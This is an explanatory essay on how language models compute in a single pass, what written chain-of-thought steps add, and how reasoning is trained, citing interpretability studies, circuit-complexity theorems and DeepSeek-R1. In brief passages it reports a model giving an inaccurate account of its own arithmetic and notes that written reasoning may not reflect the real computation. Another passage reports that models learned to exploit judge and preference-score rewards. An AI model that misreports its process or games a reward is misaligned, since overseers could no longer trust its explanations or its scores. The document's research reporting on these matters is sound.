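For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. People are more likely to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described that method.

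*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them roughly the way one adds angles on a clock face. Both accounts may be partly right, since a model can use several methods at once, but neither method resembles the one children learn at school.

The model's wrong explanation of how it worked out a sum is one of its closer resemblances to human intuition. People often have little access to the processes behind their quick answers, and they too tend to give a plausible reason. But a person's answer and explanation both come from the same experience of learning and using arithmetic. The model learned to explain sums by predicting explanations that people had written, and it learned to add by whatever method made its predictions more accurate.

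The study also found the same last-digit operation in very different texts. For example, it helped the model predict the year in a citation of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The composition claim needs operations that serve more than one purpose.

The model also had something like a feeling of knowing. Some features were active when it couldn't answer a question, and familiar names suppressed them. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model behave as if it knew something it didn't. A familiar name could also cause it to make up an answer, and people sometimes trust their first answer for equally poor reasons.

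Later passes through a language model can use the activations at earlier positions as well as the words already written, so an unwritten plan can influence a whole line of a poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

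*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) urges caution because its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts tried, the published examples are the successes, and the copy of the model used for the analysis doesn't match the original perfectly. The swap from Texas to California is still fairly convincing, because it changed the original model's answer in the predicted way. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) used similar interventions on two smaller models solving logic problems, and found signs of internal strategies that it describes as human-like.

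### Facts that the model learned separately

A successful example doesn't show how reliably a model can chain steps in one pass. Researchers usually measure this with two-hop questions, which require one fact to find the subject of another. But a model can sometimes answer these correctly without chaining the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States because its training text often mentions the country together with her name. The paper therefore excludes questions in which the person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

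In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". (Evans here is the AI researcher Owain Evans, not the psychologist Jonathan Evans.) For 450 sets of facts, they also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They then asked the models the two-hop question about 243 other sets.

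The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order in which the layers store facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so if the model retrieves the name of Russ's wife in layer 20 but Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to retrieve her birthplace. But if facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced one of the models to learn the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed.

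They suspect that the model uses one internal form of "Hay" to write the name and needs a different one to look up facts about her. Writing the name out would solve this problem, because the model would then read "Hay" as new input. If they are right, the model has trouble passing the result of one operation to the next, rather than doing either operation. Sackur and Dehaene's participants had similar difficulty chaining two operations on a digit they hadn't consciously seen.

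Llama 3 8B, then the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, did often combine the two facts, however, when they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, it learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly without writing anything first. It could recall nearly all of the invented facts but only about 65 percent of the real ones, so it combined them in roughly 30 percent of the cases where it could recall both.

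Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. An experimenter who used only invented facts would have concluded that these models can't chain two steps at all, while using only real facts would have made it hard to rule out memorised answers.

### Longer chains in newer models

Ryan Greenblatt tested more recent models on real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). One of his examples asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately:

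| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Few people could give any of these answers without a pause, but the models' accuracy drops sharply from two hops to three. If every hop succeeded independently with the same probability p, Gemini's two-hop score of 60 percent would make p about 0.77, and its three-hop score would be p³, or about 46 percent. Its actual score was 34 percent. The same calculation predicts 17 percent for Opus 4, which scored 7 percent. The third hop may be harder because the model is running out of layers, but the three-hop questions may also have involved more obscure facts.

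Progress has not been entirely steady either. Greenblatt found that Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Testing newer models is also difficult. Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison of commercial models because experimenters can't always stop these models from writing a chain of thought.

### A mechanism or a place in the argument?

"Intuition" doesn't name a single mechanism in people, since Type 1 processing includes inborn modules as well as practised skills. A forward pass can therefore count as intuition without closely resembling any other kind. If the word did name a single mechanism, the evidence would count against premise 3, because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add as people do and its quick answers have a different origin.

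The intermediate results are a more serious problem for premise 3. If a person computes 9, holds it in mind and multiplies it by 3, psychologists are inclined to call this Type 2 processing. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar in one forward pass. If the activations that carried the 9 count as working memory, then some forward passes contain a little Type 2 processing, and premise 3 is false for those passes.

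There is a good reason not to count the intermediate results within a single pass as working memory. A person can keep a number in working memory for as many steps as she likes, or replace it and begin again. Within a pass, each result can affect only later layers, and the number of layers is fixed. A model's unwritten plan for a poem has the same limit, because activations at the line break can influence only later layers at the positions that follow. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this limit, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. The measure is the length of the longest chain of calculations that never passes through something a person could read, such as a written token. In an ordinary language model, that chain ends at the last layer however long the text becomes, and theorems about computation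 of fixed depth show that some problems need a longer chain.

Premise 3 is therefore defensible if "intuition" means whatever a model can do before it has to write something down. The premise is wrong if it means that each pass performs one simple step. Human intuitions aren't simple either, since recognising a friend takes many stages of processing that nobody notices. How much a model can do in one pass depends on the model and on what it has learned. A model that can't, in one pass, name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death may still get to radon if it first writes down 86.

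## What written intermediate steps add

Premise 4 requires only a modest change to the model, and the smallest candidate is asking it to write out its working before it answers. For 17 × 24, the model might write that 10 × 24 is 240 and 7 × 24 is 168, leaving only one addition.

### Text as working memory

A person doing this sum in her head has to remember the 240, but for the model it stays in the text, where every later pass can look it up. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called such text a scratchpad. They pointed out that it lets a model spend more passes on a harder problem, and that the model no longer has to keep every intermediate result in its activations. Writing also makes a result exact. Activations can represent a number slightly wrongly, and small errors may grow over a long calculation, but a written 240 is 240 for every later pass. (A written 250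 is just as exact.)

Writing down an intermediate result also lets the model's early layers use it in later passes, even if the model only reached it in a late layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a chain of thought as a way to send signals from deep layers back to shallow ones, but adds that this can waste computation and use up the space available for text.

This text serves as working memory, and an experimenter can take it away by telling the model to answer at once. Unlike human working memory, it can hold thousands of tokens, far more than a person can keep in mind, and nothing in it fades, including the mistakes. Scratchpads also grow with the computation and, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), can become difficult to use reliably over long sequences. Other people can read the text, but it may not reflect the computation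 that produces the answer.

All this makes the text more like paper than memory, but Frankish counts work on paper as Type 2 thinking too.

### Three early experiments

Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers with up to eight digits. They trained some models only on sums and their answers, and others also on the written working, called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. On numbers with nine or ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the models with one improved with size.

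Scratchpads also helped without any change to the model's parameters. Nye and colleagues gave a 137-billion-parameter model four solved examples, then asked it to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8 percent right when it answered directly and 20.1 percent when it first wrote down the value of each term.

Having the steps in the text when the model answers seems to matter. Nye and colleagues tested whether learning to write out the steps had simply taught the smaller models more about addition. They took models that had learned to write the steps and trained them further to give the answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit.

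Soon afterwards, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that worked solutions in ordinary English were enough. They put eight of them before each question in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and the scores of the largest models more than doubled. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, report that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9 percent with examples that gave only the answers and 56.9 percent with worked ones.

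Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Using the terms System 1 and System 2, they presented the method as a way to get large models to do the slow, multi-step tasks they had been poor at.

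### Where steps help little

The same phrase made hardly any difference to some tasks and did harm on others:

| Task | Answer at once | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Easy addition and subtraction problems | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Questions about everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

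Wei and colleagues similarly found that performance improved very little or got worse on problems that took a single calculation, and improved most on the hardest set.

Some apparent gains also depend on how the experimenter asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in different words, the model got 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them. In the first comparison, the steps had probably done little more than help the model answer in the expected form.

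All these models are obsolete, but the pattern makes sense if written steps help mainly when one result depends on another, as in a long sum. The pattern fits Frankish's account less well, because he thinks that questioning themselves also helps people recall things they would otherwise have missed.

### The limit on a single pass

A hundred people can count votes faster than one person because each can take a pile, but they can't speed up a chess game by taking a move each, because every move depends on the last. A forward pass can do a huge amount of computation in parallel in each round, but the number of rounds is fixed, so a long enough chain of dependent steps won't fit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that written steps help by allowing more rounds.

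The theorems behind this idea compare transformers, the design most language models use, with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if, for every input length n, some circuit with depth at most c and at most p(n) gates solves all inputs of that length, where the constant c and the polynomial p are the same for every n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. All but NOT can take any number of inputs.

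Under suitable assumptions, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
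|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a Turing machine solves in time proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

The exact statement is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps. The left half means that the transformer can match a Turing machine step for step. The right half means that a machine with memory proportional to t(n) + log n can do whatever the transformer does, so a short chain of thought adds little.

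A Turing machine erases and overwrites the symbols on its tape, but a model can't erase its text. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having each token record what has changed on the tape. To find the current symbol in a square, the model looks up the most recent change to it. In principle, then, a model can simulate the machine without erasing anything, provided it can reliably find the latest change.

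Li and colleagues proved a related result by having each written token give the output of one gate. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", the model writes the value of "not x₁" and then reads it back to combine it with x₂. In their notation,

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

The left side is the class of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side gives the number of written steps, the length of the list of numbers at each position, and the precision of each number, which here is a constant number of bits.

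These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, which is true of ordinary models. Merrill and Sabharwal also allow each number about log(n + t(n)) bits, idealise how the layers select earlier tokens, and slightly generalise a standard operation that rescales activations. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length.

Even the limit on a single pass depends on such details. Earlier proofs applied rounding only after all the terms of a sum had been added, but real hardware rounds after each addition. Li and colleagues rounded after each addition and proved the TC⁰ limit for fixed-point numbers with about log n bits, but they left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers of similar precision. For numbers with a constant number of bits, they proved a stricter limit that excludes even MAJORITY gates. Such a transformer can't tell in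 a single pass whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

### Following five cups

Suppose that five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. A model that writes one arrangement per swap might produce this:

| Places swapped | Cups from left to right |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
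| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |

Each row depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so n swaps take n easy steps. The cups have only 5! = 120 possible arrangements, so a fixed amount of text can record any of them.

A model that has to answer in one pass can't write these rows, but it could combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. The first two swaps together put B in place 1, E in place 2 and A in place 5. The model can combine the next two swaps in the same layers, then combine the results in later layers. Each round halves the number of items, so 32 swaps take five rounds and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but with enough swaps it exceeds what a fixed number of layers can perform.

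There might be a better shortcut. To track a coin that people keep turning over, one can count the turns and check whether the total is odd, because their order doesn't matter. The order does matter when swapping cups. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. With three or four cups, one can still break the problem into a few stages in which order doesn't matter, so a fixed depth is enough. This method fails with five cups.

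Li and colleagues rely on a theorem Barrington proved in 1986 about NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. Barrington showed that a fixed-depth circuit can translate any such problem into one about rearranging five objects. So if TC⁰ circuits could follow five cups through any number of swaps, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

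*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game and chess in certain notations as examples of this hardest kind of tracking, and notes that similar problems could arise in ordinary text prediction. For instance, someone reading a program that repeatedly reassigns its variables must keep track of what has changed.

In practice, though, the limit is loose. If each of 30 layers could perform one round of combining, a single pass could follow 2³⁰ swaps, or about a billion, which is more than anyone will give a model. For ordinary lengths, the difficulty is whether training finds the method of combining swaps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

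Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five places. With them, the models could do the task well. The researchers also trained models to predict the correct intermediate arrangements without letting them read those arrangements back, but this was not enough for the task. The same kind of training did help shallow models add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, a problem they can solve in parallel. This is better evidence that reading the steps back helps than a comparison in which only one group of models is trained on the steps.

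### Is it the words or the extra passes?

Writing a chain of thought gives a model extra passes through its network as well as useful words, and the extra passes alone might explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as they did with no steps. They also did about as well as that when they wrote the chain of thought after the answer, which suggests that the steps do more than remind the model of relevant knowledge.

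However, dots can help a model that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with only 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of codes, the model has to decide whether any three have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the codes 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with a row of dots before its answer, but its accuracy stayed low when it had to answer immediately, even after five times as many training steps.

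The dots work because every token has its own activations in every layer. The model can add 01 and 10 at one dot and, in parallel, 01 and 73 at another. A later layer then checks whether any of these sums has a matching third code. But a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Even a polynomial number of dots therefore leaves the model within TC⁰, and shouldn't enable it to follow five cups for an unlimited number of swaps.

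The models learned this only when Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with written solutions whose parts were independent of one another. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason, were not enough. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that other researchers have trained models with special pause tokens and found improvements on several tests.

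*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) quantifies the difference for a simplified transformer in which each lookup selects a single earlier token. To decide whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones, such a model needs a number of real steps proportional to n. With dots alone, it needs a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Ordinary transformers can average over many tokens and may not need steps for this problem, so the gap doesn't apply to them directly.

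Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't benefit from filler on common tests, but some newer models do. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large models on questions that involve recalling two numerical facts and adding them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and counting to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but not when it came before the question, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

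The effect isn't dependable. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped a large Qwen3 model count variables, but none helped it solve a set of arithmetic problems that it almost always got wrong. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. Some filler evidently changes which task the model attempts, as well as giving it room to compute. No filler produced accuracy as high as ordinary written steps did.

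So extra passes have some value of their own, and Wei's experiment with dots understated it. But most of the benefit seems to come from writing down results that later passes can use, as we would expect from the composition claim.

### What a model could do and what it learns

The positive theorems show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the parameters by hand in their proofs, and they say this doesn't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. The limits, however, apply to trained models, because they hold for every setting of the parameters.

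*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) closes part of this gap by proving that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters a little at a time, can teach a one-layer transformer to track rearrangements if the model writes down each step. The proof covers problems as hard as the five cups. How far the skill extends to longer sequences depends on the mathematical structure of the problem. A one-layer model is much simpler than a commercial one, but the result shows that training can find the required parameters in at least some cases.

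Nye and colleagues found that the benefit of writing out intermediate steps can depend on the training data. They trained models to predict the results of real computer programs. With 374 training tasks, the model that wrote out each line's effect in a "scratchpad" solved about 5 percent of the test tasks, while the one that answered directly solved 10 percent. After the researchers added 17,000 programs written by a model, the scratchpad model rose to 17 percent and the direct one fell to 5. The first scratchpad model had been trained on too few examples to benefit from writing out the steps.

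Whether written steps help also depends on the model's size. Wei and colleagues found that a chain of thought made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters perform worse, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. In 50 wrong answers from a larger model, with 137 billion parameters, 46 percent of the chains were nearly right except for an arithmetic slip or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent.

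Written steps therefore let a model store intermediate results and carry out a longer series of operations, both of which Type 2 reasoning needs, without changing a parameter or adding a component. But something still has to choose the steps. Two of Wei's co-authors failed to write examples that got a model to reverse a five-item list, and then a third wrote some that worked perfectly. On a coin-flip task, accuracy ranged from 71.4 to 99.6 percent depending on who wrote the examples.

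In those experiments, people decided that the model should deliberate and showed it how. With "Let's think step by step", people still make that decision, but the model has to find the steps. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that neither a scratchpad nor an ordinary chain of thought maintains alternative possibilities or requires a check that each step follows from the last. A model can write down a second plan or test its own result, but only if someone asks it to or it has been trained to do so routinely.

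## Training a model to direct its own reasoning

Writing out steps lets a model store intermediate results, but something must also direct the reasoning. A good reasoner picks a useful next step, notices when a step has gone wrong, goes back to an earlier point and stops when the answer is sound. Premise 4 requires a modest change that provides this control as well as the storage, and prompting provides the control only some of the time.

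The text models learn from usually leaves out people's false starts, so a model trained to predict it tends to continue its own working as if it were a finished solution, even when that working contains a mistake. Prompting the model to check its work doesn't make it good at finding errors.

Prompts are also a poor way to control when a model stops. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* on a model they had already trained to reason at length. When the prompt set a maximum number of tokens, the model kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't count tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model complied in three of five runs, but it wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer. Telling it to think for longer could work, but gives only very coarse control.

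### Training on the chains that worked

An early way to train for better reasoning was to let a model generate its own examples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, started with a large set of questions and answers and only a few worked solutions. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Put the worked solutions in the prompt and have the model write out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
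2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If it reaches the answer, keep the reasoning but delete the hint.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, then return to step 1 with the new model.

Without the hints, this is roughly a form of reinforcement learning. If x is a question, y its correct answer, and r and ŷ the reasoning and answer that the model produces, the aim is to raise the expected number of correct answers, J. The direction in which to adjust the parameters is

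∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)],

where the sum runs over the questions and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct attempts become more likely, and wrong ones have no effect. A question that the model never gets right therefore teaches it nothing, which is why Zelikman and colleagues added the hints.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Method | Everyday knowledge | School maths problems |
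|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The hints helped most with addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next length.

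The loop needs some correct reasoning to start from, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't produce enough to start even on arithmetic. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The questions about everyday knowledge had five options, so a guess was right about a fifth of the time, and the loop kept the reasoning that came with each correct guess. The researchers tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's choice of tokens more random, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning, and the model's written arithmetic became nonsense.

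STaR gives a model some practice in choosing steps, because training keeps chains with useful steps more often. It probably teaches less about catching mistakes, since the worked solutions that set the style go straight to the answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If De Neys is right that uncertainty makes people start deliberating, this is a problem, because a model that is confident of everything lacks that signal.

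*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes extending the loop from individual reasoning steps to reasoning strategies. A model could then learn from records of how to search for a solution, as well as from the solutions.

### Thinking between the words of ordinary text

STaR depends on questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary web pages instead. The model writes a short hidden "thought" after every token of a page and then predicts what comes next. A small added network sets how much the thought changes the prediction. Training makes the model more likely to produce thoughts that improved its predictions.

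The reward for a thought is

r = log p − log p̄,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next few real tokens after that thought, and p̄ is the average over several thoughts at the same place. If one thought makes the real text twice as likely as the average thought does, its reward is log 2, or about 0.69. In one example, a page explained how to make magnesium nitride. The model's thought recalled that the reaction starts with magnesium, which helped it predict that the next step was to heat the metal.

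Quiet-STaR still uses prediction as the test but rewards the intermediate text that leads up to it, which partly answers Nordby's objection that prediction can't push a model towards deliberation. After this training, Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on school maths problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on questions about everyday knowledge, though it had not trained on either set. The intermediate text hardly improved its predictions on average, and the benefit was concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict. This is what one would expect, since some tokens, such as the one that completes "run-" in "the person is run-", are easy to predict without deliberation.

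However, Quiet-STaR doesn't train the model to choose when to think. The model writes a thought of fixed length after every token, even when it doesn't need one, which takes a lot of compute. The added network evaluates each thought only after the model has written it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest making this evaluation before the model writes the thought, so that it could skip useless ones, but they expect this to be harder to learn.

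### Rewarding answers that pass a check

OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) describes it and its successors as designed to emulate slow, deliberate thought. OpenAI attributed o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning but, as Muennighoff and colleagues note, didn't publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most detailed early account of such training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in the journal *Nature*, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1.

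Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. For R1-Zero, the engineers supplied no worked solutions, only a short instruction to reason first and then answer. A program scored the model's work by comparing final maths answers with the correct ones and running tests on code. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The engineers avoided using another neural network as the judge because models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. They also left out mathematical proofs, which a simple program can't easily check.

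The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a model's attempts at a question with each other. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, so only correctness matters, and 4 are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

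The training then adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over the attempts, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training should make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits the gain from changing an attempt's probability a lot at once. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

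This kind of reward can teach a model to correct itself, which training on finished solutions rarely does. An attempt in which the model corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer earns as much as an attempt with no mistakes, and more than one in which the mistake leads to a wrong answer. The model also chooses when to stop reasoning, because it predicts the token that marks the end. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so training also makes any useless steps in a successful attempt more likely.

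### What R1-Zero learned

Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students. During training, its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when they took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. On another set of maths problems, the model soon got more than 90 percent of the easier ones right, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the whole training run.

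The model's responses also grew steadily longer, until it was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answered, although nothing rewarded length directly. When the engineers doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 training steps, both the length of the responses and the model's accuracy jumped.

Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" as signs that the model was reconsidering its work. These words became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one response, the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and went through the steps again.

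These counts are weaker evidence of correction than they look. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the surge in "wait" happened around the time the engineers doubled the maximum response length. A model can also write "wait" and then repeat its mistake. The rise in accuracy on hard problems is better evidence that the longer responses contained useful work, though it doesn't show how much of that work was correction.

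Training the model to reason took about 101,000 processor-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. Training a base model takes very roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A processor that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need some 2.3 million hours to do that. On this estimate, learning to reason took about 4 percent as many processor-hours as learning to predict text.

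### Making the reasoning readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions. To produce R1, DeepSeek began again from the base model and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning:

1. The base model trained on thousands of readable chains of thought. Most of this material came from R1-Zero, but people and another model had rewritten it in a conversational style.
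2. Reinforcement learning again rewarded correct answers, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. The resulting model wrote many solutions, and the engineers kept about 600,000 good ones. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole collection.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with scores from networks that had learned what people find helpful and harmless.

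| Model | AIME | Chinese maths olympiad | Following instructions | Coding contest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 1444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 1534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 1687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 2029 |

The extra stages made R1 a much better assistant and a better programmer, but hardly improved its AIME score. On the Chinese olympiad, R1 did worse than R1-Zero. Training on people's preferred style of reasoning seems to have hurt its performance in mathematics, as the fall after stage 1 suggests, although Guo and colleagues attribute that fall to the small number of examples.

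Guo and colleagues used scores from preference networks for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that such scores are safe to introduce only once the model's reasoning is well established. Even then, the model learned to exploit them with longer training.

R1's chains of thought sound more human than R1-Zero's, partly because of the rewriting. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this vivid style mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and may lead users to trust the model too much. R1's tone is therefore very weak evidence about whether it deliberates as people do.

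R1 acquired some control over its reasoning. It uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on hard ones, which neither STaR nor Quiet-STaR was designed to teach, but it still sometimes reasons too long about easy questions. It also does worse when the prompt includes worked examples, even though these had been one of the best ways to help earlier models.

### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

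Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to find the simplest way to get similar results. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly on maths, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They then removed poorly formatted questions and most of those that either of two smaller models could answer. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, to predict Gemini's reasoning on these questions, without using reinforcement learning.

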